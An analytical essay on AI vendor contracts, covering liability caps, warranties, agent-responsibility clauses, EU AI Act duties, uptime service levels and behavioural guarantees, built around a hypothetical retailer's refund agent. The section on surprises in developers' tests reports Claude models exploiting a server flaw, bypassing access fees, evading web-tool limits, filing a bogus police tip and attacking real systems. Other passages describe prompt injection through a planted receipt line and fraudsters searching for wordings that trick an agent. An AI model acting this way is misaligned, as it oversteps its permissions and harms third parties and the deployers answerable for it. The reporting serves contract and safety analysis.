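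The best-known figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. The lawyer Olga Mack published them in two articles, *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* and *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts* (2025).

| Share of contracts that | AI vendors | Software services generally |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Cap the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
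| Warrant that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promise that the vendor will comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

AI contracts differ little from other software contracts in their liability caps but greatly in their warranties. AI vendors seem to have copied the cloud's limits on liability while leaving out promises that many software companies make. OpenAI's documentation warranty is therefore unusual among AI vendors. OpenAI and Anthropic are also more even-handed than most because they cap the deployer's liability as well as their own, at least outside the indemnities.

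Mack bases these figures on "a sampling" of AI contracts but doesn't give its size. The AI vendors may also be younger and smaller than the software companies, which may explain some of the difference. Some websites report the 88% as the share of vendors that cap liability at one month's fees, but Mack gives no amount for the caps, and TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* puts the norm for software services at twelve months' fees.

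Mack reports that vendors defend the missing warranties by arguing that a model's behaviour is probabilistic and keeps changing. This is a fair reason not to guarantee every answer, but a poor reason to refuse a documentation warranty, because OpenAI gives one for the same kind of product while disclaiming accuracy.

The market has no standard yet for newer clauses, such as those on training models with customers' data, so TermScout leaves them out of its ratings. It does rate liability caps and warranties, for which it can draw on thousands of contracts. TermScout sells a separate certificate for AI terms, so it has an interest in treating them as a special case, but the distinction between settled and unsettled clauses is plausible.

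*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), the largest study with a stated sample, examines the terms that companies published online for 86 products, collected between January and May 2025. The selection began with a venture-capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients were following. Of the terms studied, 97.7% excluded or limited warranties, 96.5% excluded whole categories of damages, 84.9% tried to rule out negligence claims, and 83.7% set a fixed amount or a cap on damages. The most common formula combined a fixed sum with the amount the user had paid, as in Adobe Firefly's cap of $100 or three months' payments, whichever is greater. Among the seven products with only a fixed sum, the amounts ranged from $50 to $500.

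These numbers are weak evidence about large deployers' contracts. Newman and Sawicki left out the AI infrastructure services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and several enterprise products that rely on private agreements. Many of the remaining products are apps for individuals. The study still shows that refusing warranties is normal well beyond the biggest developers.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms offered to European consumers on 6 November 2025 for six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people coded each service against 59 questions. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all six made the user liable for the output.

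Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable because an output depends on the user's request, the model and hidden instructions that the company adds to the request, and the user controls only the request. A business is in a better position than a consumer because it can test a model before launch, write some of the hidden instructions itself and have staff review the answers. But it cannot retrain the model, so the objection also applies to deployers, though with less force.

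Pandit and colleagues found that all six companies they studied gave 30 days' warning of new terms, while Newman and Sawicki found that 47 of their 86 products could change terms without meaningful notice. The findings probably differ because the six are large companies writing for European consumers, whom the law protects closely, while the 86 products include many from small companies. Even the six could change the service itself without warning.

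### When the model acts

Most of these clauses assume that a person reads the output before anything happens, but an agent may send the email or place the order itself. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, examined 14 documents covering nine AI coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. The documents were a mix of consumer and business terms, as they stood on 12 February 2026. The companies generally gave users rights in the code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. According to Treude, the documents treat an agent's actions as an extension of what its user wanted, however independently the agent acted.

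OpenAI has since made this explicit in the 13 November 2026 version of its Service Terms, which has a clause on "dots and related agentic features". The clause applies to consumers and businesses, and overrides the main agreement if the two conflict. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give agents, and is "responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf".

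The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits and reviewing what the agent does and sends. If the agent can spend money, the user is responsible for its transactions and must monitor the accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment company. The clause does not require OpenAI to keep the agent within the user's limits.

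Anthropic's Commercial Terms have much the same effect with older wording. They make the deployer responsible for "all activity under its account", a kind of clause that online services have long used for shared or stolen passwords. The clause presumably also covers what an agent does through the deployer's account.

Suppose the retailer lets an agent reorder stock, with a limit of $10,000 per order. A supplier's website is slow to confirm, and the agent places the same $10,000 order 30 times. The retailer now owes $300,000 for goods it cannot sell. OpenAI's clause makes the retailer responsible for all 30 orders. The retailer could also have set a daily limit, and OpenAI would probably argue that appropriate oversight required one.

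This is partly sensible, because only the retailer can decide whether the agent gets a company credit card, just as only a cloud customer can decide whether to put a password on its database. Making the retailer pay gives it a reason to set a low limit on the card. But a cloud customer can fix an open database by closing it, whereas an agent with the right permissions and clear instructions can still do something foolish, and the retailer did not choose that part of the risk.

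OpenAI makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps, but its agent clause omits the word "solely", so a deployer could argue that OpenAI shares responsibility for a defective agent. The deployer could also argue that an agent that ignored a direct instruction was no longer acting "on your behalf". Under either argument, the disclaimers and the cap in the main agreement would still apply.

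The duty to review is harder to meet as agents get faster. A manager can read ten draft emails before they go out, but approving every step of an agent that takes thousands of actions a day would cancel much of the saving from using it. Most deployers will check a sample or look at the records afterwards, when, for example, a supplier has already shipped goods the agent ordered.

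## Who can predict, see and control the model?

A cloud customer chooses what its servers do. The hypothetical retailer's checkout runs a program that the retailer wrote or bought, and the same order produces the same bill every time. If the bill is wrong, an engineer can look for the line of code that caused it. The vendor has to keep the program running but does not control what it does.

An AI developer shapes what its product does, though less precisely than a programmer. It trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and then trains it further on examples of good and bad behaviour. Nobody writes a line of code that sets how the model treats a late return. The model also usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers.

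Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that this breaks the usual link between control and responsibility. Their study comes from the Cloud Legal Project, which Microsoft still funds. They start from the principle that a company can sensibly be held responsible for a risk only if it knows about the risk and can control it. Developers know their models' weaknesses, but only the businesses using the models know what they will use them for, and those businesses may never learn of the weaknesses. If they are right, AI contracts lack two of the conditions that suited cloud contracts: someone can trace the cause of a failure, and the party that pays controls the risk.

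### Who controls what

The developer and the deployer each control different parts of a working AI system.

| Control | Who usually sets it | What the other side can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | Published test results, and whatever the deployer's own tests reveal |
| Safety filters | Developer, sometimes with settings for the deployer | That a filter blocked an answer, but often not why |
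| Instructions | Deployer, on top of any the developer adds | The text, if the developer may read requests |
| Connected tools | Deployer and its software suppliers | At most, what the tools send to the model |
| Permissions | Deployer | Usually nothing |
| Human review | Deployer | Usually nothing |

Training has the widest effect, and the deployer has no part in it. A deployer can test a few thousand of its own cases before launch, but its customers will soon send requests it did not think of. Safety filters are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. They mostly look for dangerous or abusive material, so a polite answer that misstates the returns policy will pass.

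Deployers steer the model mainly through instructions, which work less reliably than code. The model will usually follow an instruction such as "never refund an order after 30 days", but if the retailer programs its payment system to reject late refunds, the agent cannot issue one even if it misreads or ignores the instruction. Permissions therefore give the deployer firmer control than instructions do, but only over mistakes it can describe in advance, and a payment rule won't stop an agent from being rude to a customer.

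Human review can catch a wider range of mistakes, but it takes a lot of staff time. If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month and a person spends two minutes on each, checking them takes 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Checking only the largest 5% takes under 17 hours but misses mistakes in the smaller requests. Reed and colleagues also see a clear risk that reviewers will stop using their own judgement and approve whatever the AI suggests.

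A third company often sits between the developer and the business using the model. For example, a software firm might adapt a general model for retailers by adding its own instructions and connecting it to their order systems. Each retailer then depends on two suppliers, and the software firm may know little more about the model's training than the retailer does.

### When the developer cannot see the use

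A deployer's requests pass through the computers that run the model, but the developer may have agreed to zero data retention, which means it does not store requests or outputs after returning an answer. These agreements usually make exceptions for legal duties or suspected misuse. Banks and hospitals have obvious reasons to want this, but if an answer turns out to be wrong a month later, the developer has no copy of it.

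A developer can see even less when customers buy access to its model through a cloud company. Anthropic's March 2024 terms for customers using its models on Google's Vertex AI platform gave Anthropic no access to their prompts or outputs under that arrangement (Anthropic, 2024). It received only usage data, such as how much a customer used the service. Anthropic could have noticed that the retailer had sent 50,000 requests, but not that the model had invented a returns policy in 300 of the answers.

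Under those terms, the customer was responsible for evaluating outputs, which was reasonable since Anthropic could not read them. Anthropic was also not responsible for Google's platform. If a retailer's assistant began to give garbled answers, the retailer would first have had to work out whether the model or the platform was at fault, and Anthropic could not have helped by looking at the answers.

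This privacy is valuable, and cloud customers expect it too. But a cloud vendor can repair a server without reading the files on it, while a developer needs to see some of a model's mistakes to correct them. The developer can learn from its own tests and from examples that deployers send in, but it will miss failures that nobody reports.

### Surprises in the developer's own tests

Developers do not always foresee what their models will do, even when they run the tests themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee requirement that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its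 web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

Claude submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form, and the police complained that nobody had told them for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic considers the real-world impact of this and the other cases minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour.

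This is good evidence that a leading developer can be surprised by its own product, since Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it, but it doesn't establish how often that happens. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not disclose the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with this behaviour. The cases also come from testing and internal use, where Anthropic may try riskier tasks than a shop would.

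Anthropic found most of the cases in a review of past transcripts that began in July 2026 and was still unfinished in October. It had the transcripts because it had run the tests. If the same thing had happened at a deployer with zero data retention, only the deployer could have done that review. Anthropic reports that the new tools blocked every case it described, so such surprises can be fixed once someone finds them.

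### Tracing a wrong refund

Suppose the retailer lets an agent pay refunds. On 20 October, a shopper asks to return a $900 coffee machine that she bought on 10 August. The retailer accepts returns for only 30 days, but the agent refunds her anyway.

The retailer's instructions may have been out of date and allowed refunds within 90 days. The order system may have sent the agent the wrong purchase date. The shopper may have added a line to her photographed receipt claiming that a manager had approved the refund, a trick known as prompt injection. Or the instructions, date and receipt may all have been correct, and the model may have made a mistake. Different records are relevant to each explanation.

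| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions of the instructions | Which return period the agent had that day | Deployer |
| Tool logs | What the agent asked the order system and what came back | Deployer or its software supplier |
| Full text of the request | Planted messages, and everything else the model had to work with | Deployer if it logs requests, developer if it keeps them |
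| Permissions and approvals | Whether a person should have approved a $900 refund | Deployer |
| Model version and filter records | Whether the developer had changed something | Developer |
| Reruns of the same request | Whether the model repeats the mistake | Either side, while that version is still available |

The retailer can rule out the first three explanations with its own logs, if it kept them. It could also ask the agent why it paid, but Reed and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may be plausible but false. Rerunning the request with one detail changed at a time is more reliable. If the agent pays in 40 of 100 reruns, but in none once the purchase date is changed to "10 August", the date must have caused the problem.

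The order system had sent the date in the American style, as 08/10, and the model read it as 8 October, only 12 days before the request. The retailer could have sent an unambiguous date, and the developer could have trained the model to check ambiguous ones. Reed and colleagues expect some failures to arise this way, from choices that were each reasonable on their own. The blame for a planted message is also shared. The shopper committed the fraud, but a better model might have ignored her message, and a lower refund limit would have stopped the payment.

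The retailer holds most of these records, which helps it investigate but may not help it persuade anyone else. A developer that kept no copy of the request cannot check the retailer's logs against its own, and may suspect that the retailer altered them. The retailer cannot tell whether the developer adjusted a filter that morning. Cloudflare could establish the cause of its November 2025 outage by publishing one faulty database query, but a wrong refund may leave no evidence as conclusive.

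Even a developer with the transcripts can change its mind about what caused an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake left internet access open. The Decoder reported that the company at first classed these incidents as operational errors. It argued that the models had reasonably taken the real systems for simulations, and that a prompt stating which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents.

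By September, Anthropic had also found two recurring faults in Claude. The model tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it would take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of its task. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigate independently.

The two accounts can both be true, because a better prompt might have prevented an attack that a more careful model would not have attempted. But if a deployer had written the prompt actually used, the cause would have been the deployer's prompt under the first account and at least partly the developer's model under the second. A contract that ties payment to the cause of a failure has to specify how to treat failures with two causes and who gets to investigate them.

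### Shared responsibility, redrawn for AI

Cloud companies have published AI versions of the shared responsibility model. Microsoft's version, for its Azure cloud, has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A customer that runs its own model on rented machines handles most of this itself. A customer that buys a finished assistant such as Copilot leaves most of the first two layers to Microsoft but remains responsible for how its staff use it.

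AWS's 2023 Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts customers into five categories by how much they build, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The customer takes on more of the security work with each category. The retailer falls in the middle one, for businesses that build an application on somebody else's ready-made model.

The AWS scheme puts a retailer whose model answers questions in the same category as one whose model pays refunds, although the second can lose far more money. AWS addressed this gap in 2025 with a separate matrix that sorts agents by how much they may do without human involvement. An agent that must get approval for each action needs fewer safeguards than one that starts tasks by itself. The matrix fits the refund case better than Microsoft's layers do, because the retailer's potential loss depends mainly on what it has allowed the agent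 to do.

Both companies' guides are mainly about security, and neither is a contract. They help a customer work out who should protect the training data or control access to a tool. The agent that misread a date was authorized to use the payment system, and nobody broke in, so a customer could follow either guide and still not know who should bear the $900.

### What European law makes developers disclose

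Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model documentation that helps them understand its capabilities and limits. The Act protects trade secrets, so the documentation need not reveal everything. Reed and colleagues stress that it will also be generic. A developer has to document known biases in its training data, but it does not have to work out how the risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

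The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A company that builds a hiring system on another company's model counts as the system's "provider" and must make sure the system complies. Its duties under Articles 9 to 15 include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping records, allowing for human oversight and achieving adequate accuracy.

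Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined what this would involve. With a bank's software and compliance teams, they turned the duties into questions for the builder of a hypothetical system that reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist. They concluded that the builder depends on the model's developer for technical information and may be unable to gather the evidence it needs if the developer keeps that information secret. An open model would not fully solve this, because a company can have all of a model's parameters and still be unable to explain the model's answers.

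As adopted in 2024, Article 25(4) addresses this dependence by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Office may also recommend template terms for these agreements, but the parties do not have to use them.

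The bank may be able to negotiate for test results on CVs in Italian, but a small recruitment firm probably cannot. Reed and colleagues doubt that even larger firms will get the information they need through contracts, because suppliers guard their secrets and buyers may not know what to ask for. Article 25(4) also does not settle who pays if the information was wrong.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amending regulation, in effect since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit. For AI built into products already subject to EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. Article 25 is in the same chapter of the Act, so the duty to have a written agreement has presumably been postponed too.

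Once the rules apply, a business using a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and suspend it if a risk appears. The logs should make failures easier to trace, even if the developer has stored nothing. The retailer's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, so the retailer would decide which records to keep.

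### Whose knowledge should count for more?

Reed and colleagues want regulators to keep the business that uses an AI system primarily responsible, because it governs the service in which the AI acts. They report that the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, and that the authority then tried to blame the poorly understood model. The country's data-protection regulator rejected this excuse because the authority had decided to use the system and act on its results.

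A business can also limit what a model does without understanding it. If the retailer had set its payment system to hold refunds above $100 for approval, it would have kept its $900 whether the agent had misread a date, believed a fraudster or followed an old instruction. Reed and colleagues think a business using agents has to restrict them with technical controls like this, and that reviewing their decisions afterwards is not enough.

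Some failures, however, are visible only to the developer. If a model accepts one in 5,000 forged approvals, a shop may see one strange refund a year and dismiss it. The developer can run the case 100,000 times and find about 20 failures. It can then retrain the model, or at least warn every deployer.

Microsoft sells AI, so it benefits from the view that users should be primarily responsible. But the researchers it funds also want developers to be responsible for the risks they help create, according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This seems right in principle, although the four criteria can conflict, which would leave a judge or an arbitrator much to resolve.

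What each side knew is a particularly awkward basis for dividing liability. Reed and colleagues note that a company that monitors its AI closely creates evidence of what it knew, whereas one that barely looks can plead ignorance. A contract that charged a loss to whichever side knew more would reward the developer for skipping tests and the deployer for deleting its logs. It would be better to divide losses by what each side could have found out and prevented at reasonable cost. By that standard, the retailer should bear a $900 refund that a simple payment limit would have stopped, and the developer should bear losses from an undisclosed weakness that ordinary testing would have revealed. Under the standard contracts, the retailer would probably bear both.

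## Can a service level cover behaviour?

Several AI companies promise in service-level agreements that their models will return answers, and some also promise how fast. These agreements are much like the one for AWS's virtual servers. OpenAI and Anthropic decline to promise that a model's answers will be right.

### What AI service levels measure

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) sets monthly uptime at 99.9% for the service through which AWS rents out AI models. Microsoft (2025) sets the same level for models it sells directly on Azure. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets it at 99.5%, or 95% for some models.

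OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists 99.9% availability for a service that costs more than the standard one. A footnote in the Swedish version, *Prioritetsbearbetning för API-kunder*, limits that promise to enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers only "best-effort availability" for the standard service. The Priority Tier, which Anthropic no longer sells, targets 99.5%.

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and state a model's speed in tokens per second.

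| Company | Uptime | Speed | Credit on the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 99.9% | No promise | 10%, 25% or 100% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | A target for each model, for reserved capacity | 10% or 25% for uptime, 10% for speed |
| Google | 99.5% or 95% | 60 to 110 tokens per second, for reserved capacity | 10%, 25% or 50% |
| OpenAI | 99.9% | 50 to 100 tokens per second, on older models | Depends on the enterprise agreement |
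| Anthropic | 99.5% target, no longer sold | No promise | None stated |

Deployers can also reserve throughput, the amount of text a model will process for them each minute. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists 50,000 tokens a minute of GPT-5.4 at $300 a day with a 30-day minimum, so the smallest purchase costs $9,000. On Bedrock, requests beyond a customer's reservation go to the ordinary service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025).

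Companies tend to make the weakest promises about their newest models. OpenAI makes no speed promise for any GPT-6 model, Google's speed targets cover only three Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic never extended its Priority Tier to Claude Opus 5.5. A shortage of computing capacity may explain this, or the companies may want more experience with a model before they commit.

The credit also depends on how each provider calculates uptime. Suppose 4% of the retailer's requests fail, spread evenly over the month. Microsoft and AWS would average the failures, arrive at 96% uptime and owe a 25% credit. Google counts only stretches of at least five minutes in which more than 5% of requests fail, so it would record 100% uptime and owe nothing. Microsoft and AWS also count minutes without requests as 100% uptime, so a deployer that uses a model for two hours a day and sees half its requests fail still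 has uptime of nearly 96%.

All these formulas count error codes, the messages a server returns when it cannot complete a request. If a model invents a returns policy, its response carries no error code and counts as a success. If the response is fast, it also helps the developer meet its speed target. AWS also excludes failures caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", so a deployer may get no credit even when the model stops working.

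### How available were the models in 2026?

Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the availability of the Claude API, which deployers' software uses to reach Anthropic's models, at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April. That is roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for the 90 days to 10 June, and by 26 August its figure had risen to 99.46%. All three figures are below the Priority Tier's 99.5%, though they cover all customers, and those with priority may have had better service. Under AWS's bands, a customer would receive a 10% credit for a month at 99.17%, but customers on Anthropic's standard service had no service level to enforce.

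Anthropic also logged problems with the API on 8, 13 and 16 November, the last of them for more than an hour.

OpenAI did much better over the winter, reporting 99.99% availability for its APIs between December 2025 and March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It warned that the figure averages all models and service tiers, so availability for individual customers may have differed. In July its services had four incidents in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

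User reports suggest the same. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites Ookla's count of days when problem reports about an AI app exceeded ten times that app's median. Across four apps, the count rose from six days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT for two. The method probably exaggerates the trend for an app that is gaining users quickly, because more users send more reports and the median covers the whole period.

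Customers may receive little credit even for a long incident. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records intermittent errors in its OpenAI service for almost seven and a half hours on 29 May. A customer would have qualified for the lowest credit, $2,000 on a $20,000 bill, only if about one in ten of its requests had failed throughout that time.

These are ordinary cloud problems, and cloud contract clauses handle them about as well as they handle a server outage, because both sides can count error codes. To cover wrong answers, a contract would need a different kind of promise.

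### A service level for mistakes

Microsoft already offers a service level that covers behaviour. An appendix to its agreement applies to the filter that removes spam and viruses from business email. The filter should catch at least 99% of spam each day. If it falls short for more than a quarter of the month, Microsoft owes a credit of 25% to 100% of the month's fee. Microsoft also owes 25% if the filter wrongly blocks more than one legitimate business email for every 250,000 emails it processes, 50% if it blocks more than one in 10,000, and 100% if it blocks more than one in 100.

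A spam filter makes the same simple decision millions of times, yet Microsoft still needed many exclusions. The spam promise does not apply to email mostly in languages other than English. Legitimate email sent to the junk folder doesn't count as wrongly blocked, although many users would call that the most common mistake a filter makes. Customers must agree that the classification is subjective and accept Microsoft's "good faith estimation" of the error rate, based on evidence they supply, so Microsoft decides whether it owes them a credit.

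Suppose the retailer asks the developer for a similar promise, that the refund agent will get no more than one decision in 1,000 wrong. The two companies first have to define a wrong decision. If the retailer accepts returns for 30 days, the dates of purchase and return settle most cases. But whether the agent was polite, or gave sensible advice about which coat to buy, is a matter of opinion.

The developer and the retailer then have to agree which decisions to check. A fixed set of test cases is easy to reuse, but the developer could train the model to pass it. A random sample of real refunds is harder to game, but it requires the retailer to share its customers' data, which a zero-retention agreement is meant to avoid.

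Whoever reviews the model's decisions has to be more accurate than the model. In 10,000 decisions, a model that meets the promised accuracy makes about ten mistakes. A reviewer who misjudges 1% of cases would wrongly mark about 100 of the correct decisions as errors. Two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, would be more accurate but would cost more than twice as much.

### How many tests are enough?

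Before signing, the developer might want to show that the model meets the promise. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it passes all *n*, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

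The retailer's staff need two minutes to check a refund, which gives the following costs:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about fifty years. Software can check some answers with far less labour, but if a program could reliably decide every refund, the retailer would not need the model to do it.

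Good models can also fail the test. A model that makes one mistake in 2,000 decisions has half the failure rate the promise allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. With one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 4,700 trials to make the same claim. To have a 90% chance of passing the original test, a model could make only about one mistake in 30,000 decisions.

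Checking the promise after signing is also difficult, because the number of mistakes varies by chance from month to month. If the model's true failure rate is the promised one in 1,000, a retailer with 10,000 refunds a month should expect about ten mistakes. Fifteen would look like a breach, but chance alone would produce 15 or more in about 8% of months. The contract could avoid this argument by awarding a credit for every month with more than ten mistakes. But a model that met the promised rate exactly would then trigger the credit in about 42% of months, so the developer would want a looser limit or a higher price. A shop with 300 refunds a month would usually see no mistakes and learn very little about the model's failure rate.

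The parties also have to choose between accuracy on one attempt and consistency over several. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on one attempt. If its attempts are independent, it has an 86% chance of answering correctly five times in a row.

The single-try figure is the relevant one for the number of wrong refunds in a month. Consistency matters more to a shopper who rewords her question and gets a different answer, or to a deployer that tests each case once and assumes the result will hold.

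### When the next case is unlike the last

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 refunds perfectly in the summer. In January people return Christmas presents they did not buy, often with a gift receipt that shows no price. The summer's results are weak evidence of how the agent will handle these returns. A large number of trials can also mislead if the trials are too alike. Three hundred rewordings of each of ten refund requests make 3,000 trials, but if the model misreads the purchase date in one request, it may do so in all 300 versions.

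Fraudsters make this much worse because they don't choose their requests at random. Suppose one wording in a million gets the agent to pay a refund it should refuse. Ordinary shoppers will almost never use it, but a fraudster can have a program try variations until one works, then use that wording for every claim and share it with others. The agent's failure rate on those claims could approach 100%, although three million trials without a failure had put the rate below one in a million.

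Microsoft's virus promise avoids this problem by covering only known viruses, meaning those that widely used commercial scanners can detect. It excludes phishing and other scams, and spyware too targeted or too rare for antivirus companies to know about. The customer therefore bears the risk of attacks that the industry has not yet learned to recognise. A developer could make a similar promise about published methods of prompt injection. This would have some value, but a determined thief would look for an unpublished method, which the promise would not cover.

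### Keeping the model still

A test result applies to the model version tested, so deployers can ask for version pinning, which sends their requests to one named version until they choose to switch. OpenAI's Scale Tier sells capacity on "one specific model snapshot", and commitments to Anthropic's Priority Tier named a specific version for up to 12 months. A deployer that pins a version gives up later improvements, including fixes for mistakes it has reported.

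Pinning ends when the developer retires the version. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The retailer then has two months to choose a replacement, repeat its 3,000 trials and rewrite any instructions that the new model handles differently. If the new version fails, the retailer can't go back to the old one. Notice is useful, but a behavioural promise would also need a rule for what happens to the agreed error rate when the version changes.

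Behaviour can also change while the version stays the same, because answers depend on safety filters, hidden instructions and the software that runs the model. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three infrastructure bugs had degraded Claude's answers over the preceding weeks. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in its worst hour affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline that users were reporting. An uptime formula would have counted many of the bad answers as successes.

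A deployer can watch for such changes by sending the same few hundred test requests every day and comparing the answers. This would quickly reveal a rise in the error rate from 1% to 10%. A rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 is also tenfold, but at 300 requests a day, even one or two of the extra errors would take days to appear.

### What is a mistake worth?

Even if the error rate could be measured perfectly, the remedy would still be a problem. The longer a shop is offline, the more sales it loses, so the credits in an uptime agreement at least rise with the damage. The number of wrong answers is a much poorer guide to harm. An agent that misspells a shopper's name and one that pays a $900 refund in error have each made one mistake, but the misspelling costs the retailer nothing. The stock agent that repeated a $10,000 order made 29 mistakes and left the retailer with a $300,000 bill.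 A 10% credit on the model bill would be $2,000 in each case.

The price of a single answer is smaller still. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol in Fast mode. A refund decision that takes 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens therefore costs 1.8 cents. If the developer returned the full price of a wrong decision, the retailer would recover less than two cents of its $900.

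The developer should not necessarily pay the $900. If one decision in 1,000 goes wrong and each mistake costs $900, the expected loss is 90 cents per decision, fifty times the price of the answer. A developer that covered this loss would have to raise its price to match, or charge based on what the deployer does with the model. The retailer would probably prefer to keep the cheap model and hold large refunds for approval.

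### Where vendors already pay for results

Some vendors charge for results instead of usage. When Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation that Fin resolved and nothing for the rest. This pricing gives the vendor a direct reason to make its agent more useful, and it requires no test set or formula for credits.

But the definition of a resolved conversation matters. Intercom counted one as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. A shopper who is wrongly told that she has 90 days to return a coat will leave satisfied, so the retailer pays 99 cents for an answer that may also cost it the price of the coat. A conversation that a customer abandons in frustration may also count as resolved. Payment per resolved case therefore protects the deployer from paying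 for a useless agent, but gives it little protection against one that gives convincing wrong answers.

Fraud screening is a stronger counterexample. Riskified uses machine learning to decide which online card orders a merchant should accept. Under its chargeback guarantee, if it approves an order and the cardholder's bank later reverses the payment as fraudulent, Riskified reimburses the merchant for the value of the order, rather than for part of its monthly bill. These payments are a major part of the cost of revenue in Riskified's accounts, so it evidently honours the guarantee.

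Riskified can offer the guarantee even though fraudsters constantly attack the system. It sees orders from many merchants, can refuse the ones it distrusts, and can raise its price if losses grow. It knows the amount at risk on each order before it decides, and the reversed payment gives both sides a third-party record. The model doesn't have to stay on one version either, because Riskified pays for the mistakes that actually happen and can change the model whenever that would reduce them.

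A refund agent has some of the same advantages. A wrong refund costs at most the price of the goods, and the shop's records settle most disputes about dates, though there is no bank outside the contract to confirm the mistake. A developer selling general access to a model may not know that the shop uses it for refunds. A software firm that sells only refund agents does know, and it could use records from thousands of shops to estimate its losses and price a guarantee. It would still pay the developer for every token, whether the answer was right or wrong, so it would bear the cost of the model's mistakes unless it bought insurance.

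## How far can indemnities reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic cover deployers for one kind of bad output, an answer that copies a protected work. If the work's owner sues the deployer, the developer will usually defend the case and pay the judgment, and the developer's liability cap does not apply. For a retailer that spends $240,000 a year with OpenAI, OpenAI could have to pay a $2 million judgment if its model copied a magazine article, but would probably pay nothing if the model misstated the retailer's returns policy.

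### How the promises spread

*OpenAI's Copyright Shield broadens user IP indemnities for AI-created content*, by the law firm Proskauer, traces these indemnities back to June 2022, when GitHub agreed to cover some infringement claims over code from its Copilot tool. GitHub covered only customers who used a filter that blocks code matching public code on GitHub. Adobe and Shutterstock made similar promises for AI-generated images in the summer of 2023.

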